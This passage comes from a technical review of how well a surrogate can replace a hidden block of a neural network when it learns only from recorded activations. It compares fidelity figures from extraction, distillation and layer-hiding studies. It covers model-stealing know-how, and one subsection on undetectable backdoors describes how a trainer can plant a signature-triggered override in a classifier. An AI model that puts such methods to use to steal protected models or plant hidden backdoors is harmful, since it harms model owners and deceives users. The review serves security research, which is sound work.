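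That loss can be large. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can degrade a model about as much as cutting its training computation to 10 percent of the original. According to the survey, the field also lacks good measures of the effect on a model's output.

Two newer papers report the activation error and the output error separately. *VASAE* (2026) measures the output side by the share of prediction loss that a reconstruction recovers:

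1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss),

where "zeros" means replacing the whole activation with zeros. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeros raise it to 13, and the reconstruction gives 3.5. The reconstruction then recovers 95 percent. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation as its floor instead of zeros. If the average activation gives a loss of 8, the same reconstruction recovers only 90 percent, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

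*SharedSAE* also reports the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The loss is related to task accuracy because it compares the model's predictions with the actual text, while the KL divergence is related to fidelity because it compares them with the original model's predictions.

### Replacing blocks to make a model cheaper

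Companies also replace blocks to make models run faster. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) describe the chip maker NVIDIA's method in *Puzzle*. They trained faster replacements for the layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer language model. Each replacement received the original model's activations and learned to match the original layer's output. The training loss was the replacement's squared error divided by the squared error of an all-zero output.

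They then assembled a faster model from the stand-ins and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations. The original averaged 85.48 across the two tests, and the assembled model averaged 82.55, or 97 percent of the original's score. Matching layers one at a time had preserved most of the network's ability. When they applied the method to a smaller model with 8 billion weights, the assembled version kept only 90 percent of the original's score.

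Bercovich and colleagues attribute part of the loss to accumulated errors. Each replacement block was trained on perfect inputs, but in the assembled model it receives the output of other imperfect replacements. The team therefore trained the assembled model as a whole to match the original, which raised the larger model to 99.6 percent and the smaller one to 97 percent. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain was in conversation. Its MMLU score rose only from 65.25 to 65.46, so judged by MMLU alone, the extra training would have seemed almost useless.

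They also compared several objectives for this last stage, in shorter runs on the larger model:

| Objective in the last stage | Benchmark average | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.55 | 0.19 |
| Predict the next token of real text | 77.83 | 0.31 |
| Match the layers' outputs | 83.40 | 0.16 |
| Match the network's outputs | 83.07 | 0.10 |
| Match both | 84.16 | 0.11 |

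Training on real text made the model worse at the benchmarks and less like the original. Matching only the network's outputs gave the lowest divergence from the original's predictions, but also matching the layers' outputs gave the best benchmark score. Matching activations can therefore improve the final answer, although the stitching experiments show that it isn't required.

A replacement block that is better for one task can be a worse substitute overall. In a step of *Puzzle* that closely resembles the test of a replacement block, Bercovich and colleagues put each candidate alone into the otherwise unchanged network and measured the effect on its output to decide which ones to use. In one trial, they chose blocks by their scores on half of the MMLU subjects. Compared with choosing by KL divergence, this raised the score on the other half from 64.94 to 66.24 but lowered the MT-Bench score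 from 8.06 to 7.57.

These results don't predict what an outsider could achieve. NVIDIA had all the original weights and used them to initialize many of the replacement blocks. But it also replaced many layers at once, whereas a single replacement block behind an unchanged prefix always receives the correct input, so it can't compound errors from earlier replacements.

### Hiding the first layers or the last

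Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tried all three objectives on five language models with some of their layers hidden. The models had from 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. The attacker knows the design of the hidden layers but not their weights, and can query the model and see what those layers output. The replacement starts from random weights and learns from 51,000 examples, half of them exam questions and half everyday instructions. The attacker chooses these prompts rather than collecting them passively, but they are ordinary text, not probes.

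The paper scores each surrogate by dividing its benchmark result by the victim's and averaging this ratio over 16 benchmarks. These are the averages for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, in percent:

| Training objective | Last layer hidden | First two layers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Match the block's outputs | 77.4 | 22.4 |
| Match the network's outputs, exposed layers fixed | 78.1 | 22.6 |
| Match the network's outputs, exposed layers retrained | 77.9 | 21.9 |

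Hiding the entire network gave a figure of 22.8 percent, so hiding two early layers protected the model about as well as hiding all 80. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference between the one late layer and the two early ones in the table, because the surrogate still kept about 75 percent when Huang and colleagues hid the last two layers.

The choice of objective made almost no difference. This is unsurprising for the last layer, because little follows it except the step that turns its output into scores for each token, so errors have little opportunity to grow. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the objectives would compare for a block in the middle of a network.

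A score of 22 percent is close to guessing. With the first two layers hidden, the surrogate got 50 percent on a benchmark with two choices per question and 23 percent on MMLU, which has four. It scored almost zero on mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that required it to write out a fact.

The results behind the last layer's average also vary widely across tasks. The retrained surrogate kept 100 percent of the victim's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 97 percent on MMLU. It kept 80 percent on school mathematics, 59 percent on programming and only 40 percent on NaturalQuestions, which asks for facts and accepts only an exact match. Most of its best results came on tasks that offer a choice of answers, where a small shift in the scores for each choice often doesn't change their ranking. Writing an answer takes a series of correct tokens, so a surrogate has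 more chances to go wrong. That would explain much of the pattern, although Huang and colleagues don't test it.

#### More data and the MMLU questions

More training data helped much only when the hidden layer was late in the network. On Llama2-7B, a smaller relative, Huang and colleagues increased the training set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples and also retrained the exposed layers. The surrogate's average rose from 86.5 to 96.9 percent with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3 to 25.8 percent with the first layer hidden. The larger sets also added new kinds of text, such as medical questions and conversations, so the gain may come from variety as well as quantity.

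Half of the basic training set comes from MMLU, which is also one of the 16 benchmarks. These examples come from MMLU's auxiliary training questions, which are separate from its test questions. The paper reports no check for questions that appear in both sets, so some may overlap. Even if none do, the surrogate was trained on exam questions of the same kind.

This may be why the Llama2-7B surrogate scored 110 percent of its victim's result on MMLU, with roughly 50 percent of answers correct against the victim's 46. By the bounds in the previous section, those accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from very low to about 95 percent. Huang and colleagues call the last-layer surrogate "functionally equivalent", but their evidence is benchmark scores rather than an answer-by-answer comparison with the victim.

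#### Why depth might matter

The advantage of hiding early layers begins to fade at different depths in different models. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, Huang and colleagues put this point around layer 14. Surrogates kept 51 percent of the victim's average score when only layer 20 was hidden and 86 percent when only layer 30 was, compared with 31 percent when the whole model was hidden. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, surrogates kept 29 percent when the first two layers were hidden, but 56 percent when the next two were hidden instead.

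The bound on amplification suggests one reason, which is that more layers follow an early block, so its errors have more chances to grow. Huang and colleagues also give a theorem about an idealised language model in which an attacker has replaced one layer. The model has infinitely many layers, each containing only attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. If the replaced layer comes before a certain fraction of the depth, then for almost any weights that random training might produce, the output collapses, meaning that the vectors for all the tokens point the same way. If the layer comes later, at least one network avoids the collapse for some input, whatever weights the replacement has.

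The theorem gives the experiments limited support. Its second half proves only that such a network exists, not that late layers are easy to copy in general. Its first half doesn't rule out that the victim's own output collapses too, in which case the theorem doesn't separate the copy from the original. Most importantly, the collapse requires infinite depth. In a real network, L is finite over any bounded range of activations, so a close enough copy of an early layer would produce nearly the same scores as the original. The experiments show that these training runs didn't produce a close enough copy.

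Among real models, OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million weights, is also an exception. When Huang and colleagues hid its first layers, surrogates kept 89 percent of the victim's average score. The middle was the best place to hide layers, but surrogates still kept 81 percent, compared with 61 percent when the whole network was hidden.

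## What recorded activations leave undetermined

The phone's owner can tell from a log of boundary activations exactly what the shielded block did with each recorded vector, but must infer how it treats any other vector. Some of these inferences are much safer than others, depending on where the other vectors come from.

### Ordinary, reachable and arbitrary activations

A claim that a replacement matches the original "everywhere" can refer to three sets of activations, each contained in the next:

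- ordinary activations, which the prefix produces from ordinary inputs, such as patients' photographs of moles
- reachable activations, which the prefix can produce from some permitted input, such as any image of the right size
- arbitrary activations, meaning all vectors of the right length

Passive collection records only the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Jagielski and colleagues say that fidelity is much easier to achieve than functional equivalence because natural data tend to lie close to a low-dimensional set within the space of all possible inputs.

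The reachable set can also be a tiny part of the set of all possible block inputs. If the prefix outputs 1,000 numbers and ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, its outputs can have only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of plus and minus signs. A prefix that outputs more numbers than it takes in misses even more of the space. For example, if it turns two numbers into three, its outputs form at most a creased surface in three-dimensional space, so it cannot reach almost all of the points in that space.

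Someone selling a pirated skin-cancer app needs the replacement block to match the original on ordinary activations. Adversarial images still pass through the prefix, so they involve reachable activations, especially those close to ordinary ones. If the exposed layers are unchanged, whether the whole surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim also depends only on reachable activations. Arbitrary activations matter to someone who wants the block itself, perhaps to attach it to a different prefix.

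### A perfect fit with the wrong weights

Suppose the block takes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and computes 3a₁ + a₂. Every recorded activation has the form (t, 2t), such as (1, 2) or (4, 8), so every recorded output is 5t. A replacement of the form w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ matches all the records if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (3, 1), (5, 0) and (1, 2).

A common choice among them is the least-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also reaches this solution if both weights start at zero. Here it is (1, 2), whose sum of squares is 5, compared with 10 for the true weights. The replacement a₁ + 2a₂ matches the original exactly on every record and will do so on every future record of the same form, but at (1, 0) it outputs 1, where the original outputs 3.

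The original block's output minus the replacement's is 2a₁ − a₂, which is zero whenever a₂ is twice a₁. The recorded activations never vary in the direction (2, −1), so they don't show how the block responds to changes in that direction. Recording a million more activations like these would only repeat the same equation. In general, determining the weights of a linear block with d inputs requires d linearly independent activations, and d may be in the thousands.

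Whether the error matters depends on which vectors the prefix can produce. If it can produce only vectors of the form (t, 2t), the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim even though its block is wrong. But if an unusual photograph produces (1, 0), the two networks may give different outputs for it.

Non-linear networks can also predict well with wrong weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small networks using privileged information about the originals. When they withheld the original weights from the step that determines each neuron's sign, more signs came out wrong, but the copies still agreed with the originals on most predictions.

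### Directions that barely vary

Real activations are more likely to vary a little in some direction than not at all. If the block is exactly linear and the recordings are exact, even a little variation is enough to determine how the block responds in that direction. In the example above, adding the record (1, 2.001), with output 5.001, gives a second equation, and the only solution is the true one, (3, 1). But if the device rounds outputs to two decimal places, the recorded output is 5.00, and the solution becomes (5, 0).

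Rounding is one source of noise here. Another is any part of the block's behaviour that the replacement is too simple to express. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, n the number of records, and λ the variance of the activations along some direction. Least-squares regression estimates the block's coefficient for that direction with an error variance of about

σ² / (nλ).

On ordinary inputs, this error is multiplied by an activation component with variance λ, so it adds about λ · σ²/(nλ) = σ²/n to the mean squared error. Because λ cancels, a direction that hardly varies adds no more error on ordinary inputs than one that varies a lot.

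The table gives typical sizes (standard deviations) for 10,000 records and noise of 0.1.

| Variation along the direction | Error in the coefficient | Error added on ordinary inputs | Records needed for a coefficient error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 billion |

In the last row, the coefficient is off by about 1, which could be as large as the coefficient. An unusual input that moves the activation by 1 in that direction would cause an error a thousand times larger than the error on ordinary inputs. Testing the replacement on fresh ordinary records would not reveal this, because all four directions add the same small error on those records. Collecting more records helps slowly, since halving the error in a coefficient takes four times as many.

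### Units that stay off

Non-linear blocks can also hide entire components. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it is off whenever z is zero or less. Suppose the block takes in a single number and computes

h(a) = a + 4 · max(0, a − 5),

and every recorded a lies between 0 and 3. The unit is off throughout, so the replacement ĥ(a) = a fits perfectly. At a = 6, the original outputs 10 and the replacement outputs 6. The records are equally consistent with an outgoing weight of 4, −4 or 400. This unit differs from the dead neurons described earlier, which contribute nothing on any input.

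Recorded activations also don't show the bend in a unit that is always on. For example, max(0, a + 1) bends at −1 but equals a + 1 for every a above zero, so records with only positive values of a fit both functions equally well.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines success relative to a chosen region of inputs. It ignores neurons that are always off in that region and treats those that are always on as part of a linear step. A weight counts as "effective" only if it can influence the output somewhere in the region. In two trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, the paper classed about 100 weights as not effective, even though each input number could range from −1,000 to 1,000.

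Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found something similar in a larger network. They simulated an attacker with noise-free power measurements of the sums computed inside each layer, which provide much more information than a shielded block's boundary activations. The attacker couldn't recover some weights in a late layer of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, because their input was always zero. The attacker's copy still matched the original's accuracy of 92.78 percent. The weights that Qaiss and colleagues call functionally inactive are only certain to be inactive for the images they used. If another image gave one of these weights a non-zero input, a wrong guess at its value could change the result.

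On a smaller network, 5,000 images were enough to make a copy about as accurate as the original, but even 150,000 did not allow every weight to be recovered exactly. The measurements had no noise, so a weight came out wrong only when a wrong value fitted the measurements for every image as well as the correct value did. Some of these errors are harmless because the computer's rounding removes their effect.

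#### Rare units

Other units do switch on in ordinary use, but rarely. Suppose one switches on for one ordinary photograph in 100,000. There is then about a 90 percent chance that a log of 10,000 photographs includes none that switch it on, and the log would need about 300,000 photographs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Learning what the unit does takes many more. If it has 1,000 incoming weights, a learner needs at least about 1,000 records in which it is on, and collecting them would take some 100 million photographs.

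But a unit that is active this rarely also does little harm on ordinary inputs, so a log can be enough to establish fidelity even when it doesn't determine the function. If the replacement and the original agree on 10,000 fresh, independently drawn ordinary inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.03 percent of such inputs.

### What choosing the inputs changes

Someone who can feed vectors directly into the block needs only one more record to determine both weights in the linear example. The vector (1, 0) gives an output of 3, so w₁ = 3, and the earlier equation then gives w₂ = 1. Feeding a = 6 into the ReLU example reveals the hidden unit. If ordinary activations vary by only 0.01 in some direction, direct inputs could vary by 1, and 10,000 of these records would give as much information about that direction as 100 million ordinary ones.

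Choosing photographs settles the linear example only if some image produces a vector off the recorded line, such as (1, 0).

Being able to choose a network's inputs doesn't guarantee that the recorded activations will be informative. Qaiss and colleagues compared natural photographs with images made of random pixels as inputs for their simulated attack. The random images led to more wrong weights in nearly every layer, and the difference grew in the deeper ones. They suggest that natural photographs produce more varied activations deep in the network. They didn't train replacement blocks, but a lack of variety would be a problem there too, so activations recorded from natural photographs may be more useful for learning a late block than those recorded from random images.

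Carlini and colleagues' attack computes a network's weights directly from chosen inputs. They liken it to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a codebreaker picks the messages to be encrypted. In 2025, Liu and colleagues applied this approach to networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. They recovered all the weights that mattered for 73 to 75 percent of the input region, assuming unrestricted queries and raw 64-bit outputs. Qaiss and colleagues write that such methods don't apply to the larger, 16-bit networks they studied.

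### Differences that testing can't find

Even someone who can choose any input may need an impractical number of queries to determine what a network computes. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with a family of small networks that output zero unless k specific pixels all have values in narrow ranges. Three ReLU units per pixel produce a bump over the right range, and a final unit gives a nonzero output only if all k bumps are present.

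If each pixel has 256 possible values and k is 4, such a network needs only 12 units in its first hidden layer, but its output is non-zero on at most one image in 4.3 billion. The family has about 4.3 billion members, one for each combination of ranges. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of them, so identifying the network takes about 4.3 billion queries in the worst case. Each additional pixel multiplies the number of queries by 256. A replacement that always outputs zero would have about a 79 percent chance of passing a test on a billion random images.

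#### Checking equivalence with both sets of weights

Checking whether two networks are equivalent is hard in general, even with the weights of both. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

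Take the list 3, 5, 9. One network always outputs zero. The other has three on-off inputs, one for each number, and adds up the numbers whose inputs are on. If the sum is z and the target is T, it outputs

max(0, z − T + ½) + max(0, z − T − ½) − 2 · max(0, z − T),

which is ½ when z equals T and zero for every other whole number. With a target of 11, no selection works, so the networks are functionally equivalent. With a target of 12, they differ on exactly one input, the one that selects 3 and 9. Three numbers give only eight inputs to check, but 300 numbers give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A fast, general test of equivalence would have to solve every such puzzle.

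The layer-by-layer comparison by Carlini and colleagues can still bound the error for a particular pair of networks, but it needs the original network's weights, which a shielded block hides.

#### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can deliberately create differences that nobody else can find. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the classifier's answer with whatever answer the trainer wants. The trainer can trigger this by slightly altering any input.

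Every ordinary input therefore has a nearby input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. But without the key, no efficient procedure can find any of these nearby inputs, even if it can read the backdoored network's weights. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

If a shielded block contained such a check, a replacement trained on ordinary records would almost certainly lack it. The two blocks would give the same output for every input that anyone without the key could find, but they would not be functionally equivalent. A pirate would lose nothing by missing the backdoor, but couldn't truthfully claim to have an exact copy.

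This construction hides the inputs that trigger the backdoor, but someone who reads the weights might recognise a signature check and realise that a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues have another construction that hides the backdoor's existence from someone with all the weights and training data, but they prove this only for networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

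*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor can't have this kind of secrecy if it enters a network only through the labels of its training examples. The network must have learned from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples could find the triggers by repeating the training. But the defender's examples would have to include triggers, and a log of ordinary activations normally would not.

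### Blocks from ordinary training

There is no obvious reason why training on photographs of moles would lead a network to develop a signature check, or a response to one image in 4.3 billion. The hardness proofs show that no efficient method can recover or compare every possible network, but they don't show that the networks companies train are hard to copy. Jagielski and colleagues say that any efficient method must make assumptions that exclude the hard cases. Carlini and colleagues copied a trained digit-recognition network almost exactly, so that network was evidently not a hard case.

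Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem about deep networks with random weights. For a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, the number of examples needed to copy such networks grows exponentially with depth. But random weights are a poor model of trained ones. In the power-measurement simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the attack recovered no correct weights from the fourth or fifth layer onward in two networks with random weights, but got much further in a trained network of the same design.

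Ordinary training can still leave part of a block's behaviour to chance. Suppose the company trained the linear block by gradient descent, and its activations during training also had the form (t, 2t). The training data then fixed only w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights ended up at (3, 1) rather than at another pair on that line because of the random weights that training started from. A replacement that starts from different random weights will probably end up at another pair and give a different answer at (1, 0). Neither answer is the correct one, because the training data didn't determine the answer there. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar argument about whole networks. They argue that even someone with all of the victim's training data would also have to reproduce the random choices in its training.

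The replacement can also match the original on inputs where the records don't determine its output. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks any weights that the data don't fix. If both the company and the copier use a little weight decay, both blocks end up close to (1, 2) and agree even at (1, 0). A deep block can differ from its original in many more ways than this one, and only a direct comparison on unusual inputs can show how often it does.

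## How often learned copies agree with the original, on and off ordinary inputs

Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison directly, on whole networks rather than single blocks. They imagined a copier who has the victim network's design, training images and training settings, so that only chance can make the copy differ from the original.

### Training the same network again

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Jagielski and colleagues had the victim model label a set of pictures, then trained copies on those labels in the ordinary way. Training varies between runs because the starting weights and the order of the pictures are random, and because the graphics chip may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how they are rounded. Fixing a seed, the number from which a random-number generator starts,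 makes the starting weights or the picture order repeatable, but it doesn't control the chip's order of addition.

The experiment used ten trained copies for each combination of seeds and measured agreement on three kinds of input: ordinary test pictures, adversarial pictures made against the original network by changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, and uniform noise, where every pixel is random. Agreement is given as a percentage.

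| Inputs | Victim's seeds for both | Victim's picture order only | Victim's starting weights only | Different seeds for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial pictures | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Uniform noise | 65.7 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 |

The networks were about 90 percent accurate. When a copy was trained with different seeds from the original, their answers differed on about 7 percent of test pictures, 33 percent of adversarial pictures and 40 percent of noise images. Using one of the original's two seeds didn't help, but using both raised agreement by 0.3 percentage points on test pictures, 6.5 on adversarial pictures and 5.5 on noise, so chance had more influence on the answers to unusual inputs. Among the test pictures, the copies agreed with the original most often on the most typical examples of each class.

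Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even someone with the victim's exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4 percent. That number is at most a ceiling for ordinary supervised training on this dataset. The paper is also unclear about what its figures compare, because the text describes them as agreement among the ten copies, while the caption of the results table calls them fidelity.

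Whenever two copies give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the victim. If two copies disagree on 6.6 percent of pictures, their rates of disagreement with the victim must therefore average at least 3.3 percent, so their average fidelity could be at most 96.7 percent. If the figures instead compare copies with the victim, then chance was not the only difference between their training runs, even when the seeds matched, because the victim presumably learned from the true labels and the copies learned from the victim's answers.

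Another reason the noise figures are hard to interpret is that networks often put most noise images in the same few classes. Unrelated networks can therefore agree on much more than the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten classes. For example, if two networks each classify 75 percent of the noise images as bags, they must agree on at least half of the images.

The fidelity measured in this experiment is also not an upper limit for larger networks or for a replacement block. These copies learned from at most ten numbers per picture. A log of boundary activations may hold thousands per photograph, and the surrogate keeps the victim's exact prefix and suffix. Both advantages should raise fidelity on ordinary inputs, but the experiment can't show by how much.

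### Students that could match their teachers

Chance would matter less if training reliably found a perfect match whenever one existed. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does by giving the student the same design as its teacher, so that the student would be a perfect copy if it had the teacher's weights.

A student network trained to copy a small network that reads handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test digits. The teacher had learned from only 200 digits, and the student learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 additional handwritten characters. But when Stanton and colleagues used ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test photographs stayed below 80 percent. Adding 50,000 synthetic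 images to the training set raised agreement, but not to 80 percent.

One possible explanation is that the training data don't determine how the student behaves on other inputs. A log of activations can have the same limitation. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the data, using a combination of five networks as the teacher. The best method raised agreement between student and teacher on test data to 86 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for simple flips and crops. Adding random noise or photographs from an unrelated dataset lowered agreement.

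The other explanation is that training fails to make the student match its teacher, even on the training data. Stanton and colleagues found strong evidence for this with ResNet-20, a smaller network. The student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of the training photographs after 300 passes through them, and on 83 percent after 5,000. They also started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. If the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, training got stuck at a poor match, but at 37.5 percent it reached nearly perfect agreement. Giving the student the teacher's *initial* weights had no effect on test agreement, which was 77 percent either way. This fits the finding on Fashion-MNIST that sharing only the starting weights doesn't help.

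More data can reduce one of these problems and worsen the other. With the 50,000 synthetic images, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher more often on test photographs but less often on the larger set it was trained on, where agreement fell to 95 percent. It is therefore useful to check a replacement block's agreement on the recorded pairs, because if ĥ cannot reproduce the outputs it was trained on, gaps in the log are not the only problem.

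Closer matching did not always make the student more accurate. When the teacher was a single ResNet-56, the student could be more accurate than its teacher, and adding data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate combination of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. Copying helps when the teacher is right more often than the student would be on its own, but the student also copies some of the teacher's mistakes. In another experiment, students trained on photographs from outside the teacher's training set matched the teacher more closely, but were less accurate, than students trained on photographs from that set.

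The gap also appeared in larger and different tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single teacher was 74.8 percent accurate and its student 75.3 percent, but they agreed on only 85.5 percent of test photographs. When the networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, agreement was 86.5 percent.

### Agreement between language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. For mathematics and common-sense questions, they measured how often the student's final answer matched the teacher's and calculated the rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between this agreement and the student's performance. The correlations were negative on all six mathematics tasks, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, but only two were statistically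 significant. On the eight common-sense tasks they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant.

The negative figures may relate agreement to improvement rather than to accuracy itself. In their analysis of model size, Ramesh and colleagues use "student performance" to mean the improvement that distillation brings. If it means the same here, the students that improved most were not the ones that agreed most with their teachers. Agreement and accuracy could still be closely linked, since the two can't differ by more than the teacher's error rate.

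Ramesh and colleagues also compared the wording of the students' reasoning with that of their teachers. Similarity in wording did not correlate significantly with performance on any of the 11 tasks they tested, so a student may reach the right answer by reasoning differently from its teacher.

For free text, another test is whether a judge can tell the two models apart. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) calls a student indistinguishable if no judge of a specified kind, with limited queries and computing power, can identify the source of a response with an advantage greater than ε. Because the definition also specifies the prompts, it guarantees no more about unusual inputs than a fidelity score does. In the paper's experiments, distillation made it harder, but still possible, to tell students from their teachers.

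### Training for agreement directly

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, blame low fidelity partly on how attackers train copies. They argue that standard training aims to learn a task, when it should aim to learn a particular model. Even when they gave an existing attack the victim's architecture, initial weights, training data and settings, it reached only 94.25 percent fidelity on CIFAR photographs.

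Their alternative starts the copy closer to the victim, widens its layers, and adds a final round of training on all the collected answers. They added it to three existing attacks. Two generate large numbers of artificial queries, and the third, ActiveThief, selects real images. The table gives fidelity on ordinary test images, in percent.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, before | Fashion-MNIST, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
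|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, artificial queries | 58.6 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 99.0 |
| MAZE, artificial queries | 71.5 | 96.5 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| ActiveThief, real images | 78.1 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 87.9 |

Two of the Fashion-MNIST results exceed the 93.4 percent from Jagielski and colleagues, so that figure isn't a general limit for copies that learn from a victim's answers. But the largest gains came with artificial queries, which can't be used when collection is passive. Real images are the closest of the three to a log of ordinary use, and with them fidelity stayed below 90 percent on both datasets.

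Much of the improvement came from the wider layers. On CIFAR-10 with DFME, widening the copy alone raised fidelity to 97.9 percent. The full method added another point of fidelity, but accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. Making the copy deeper instead gave worse results, and Stanton and colleagues had also gained only 2 to 3 points from doubling a student's depth.

Two copies with the same high average fidelity may also disagree with the original model on different inputs, such as different patients' X-rays. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) made thousands of variants of each stolen copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. For chest X-rays, the variants' fidelity to the original model stayed close to 96 percent. No variant disagreed with the unaltered copy on more than about 4.4 percent of X-rays, yet at least one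 variant disagreed with it on 30 to 74 percent of them, depending on the attack and the share of units switched off. This range doesn't mean that a typical copy is wrong that often, since it partly reflects the number of variants, each of which is another chance to disagree.

### Measurements away from ordinary inputs

Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity only on test data of the ordinary kind. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, also measured it on uniform noise. Their copies learned from the victim's top answers alone. With one of the attacks they tried, copies of conventional networks agreed with their victims as follows:

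| Victim's task | Test images | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 62.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80.7% | 66.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 24.9% | 60.3% |

The digit copies agreed very closely with the victim on ordinary inputs but much less on noise. The photograph copies agreed very poorly with their victim on ordinary inputs, yet matched it on noise about as often as the digit copies matched theirs. This is probably because victim and copy put much of the noise in the same class, though Moshruba and Parsa don't test this. Agreement on noise also varied by up to 18 points between runs. A single noise score is therefore poor evidence for or against a copy, and unusual photographs would make a more informative test.

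*StolenLoRA* (2025) uses more natural data to study copies of models adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights for a public, pretrained model. The experiment trained a substitute on the victim's own training data, then compared the two models' predictions on the victim's held-out test images and on a broad collection of web images. The predictions were close on the test images but diverged on the web images, which the paper attributes to the two models' different pretrained bases. A surrogate with the victim's exact prefix and suffix would avoid this mismatch outside the block, but the block itself could still diverge.

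Much research on unusual inputs doesn't measure agreement. For example, *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests distilled students on photographs with fog, motion blur and other corruptions, but reports how much more accurate they are than a baseline student. That accuracy gain can increase even when fidelity falls.

#### Replaced blocks

Studies that replace only part of a network report agreement mostly on ordinary inputs. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) queries one block of a transformer classifier directly, then replaces it. Direct querying requires more access than passive collection.

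Accuracy fell from 79.2 to 77.9 percent, but the copy and the original gave different answers on 7.2 percent of test inputs. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing part of each of the 12 layers of the image model CLIP with stand-ins lowered accuracy from 74.3 to 72.9 percent and changed 9.8 percent of the answers.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) replaces blocks of the language model Mistral 7B with linear maps. Replacing only the last block raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the share of variance that the linear maps explained fell from 94 to 60 percent. Part of the damage came from accumulated error, as in *Puzzle*, but the later replacements also received activations unlike those used to fit them. An unusual input could produce the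 same mismatch even when only one block is replaced.

*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. It fits simple substitutes for consecutive blocks of two language models on Wikipedia text, leaves the other layers unchanged, and also evaluates the modified models on a different kind of text. It measures the error at the block's boundary, the divergence between the original and modified models' predictions, and the prediction loss. But its blocks are not shielded, and it doesn't report how often the original and modified models give the same answer.

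No published study appears to measure how often a network agrees with the original on off-distribution inputs when its replacement block was trained only on passively recorded activations. Evidence from copies of whole networks suggests that agreement would be lower than on ordinary inputs, but it isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

### The retraining baseline

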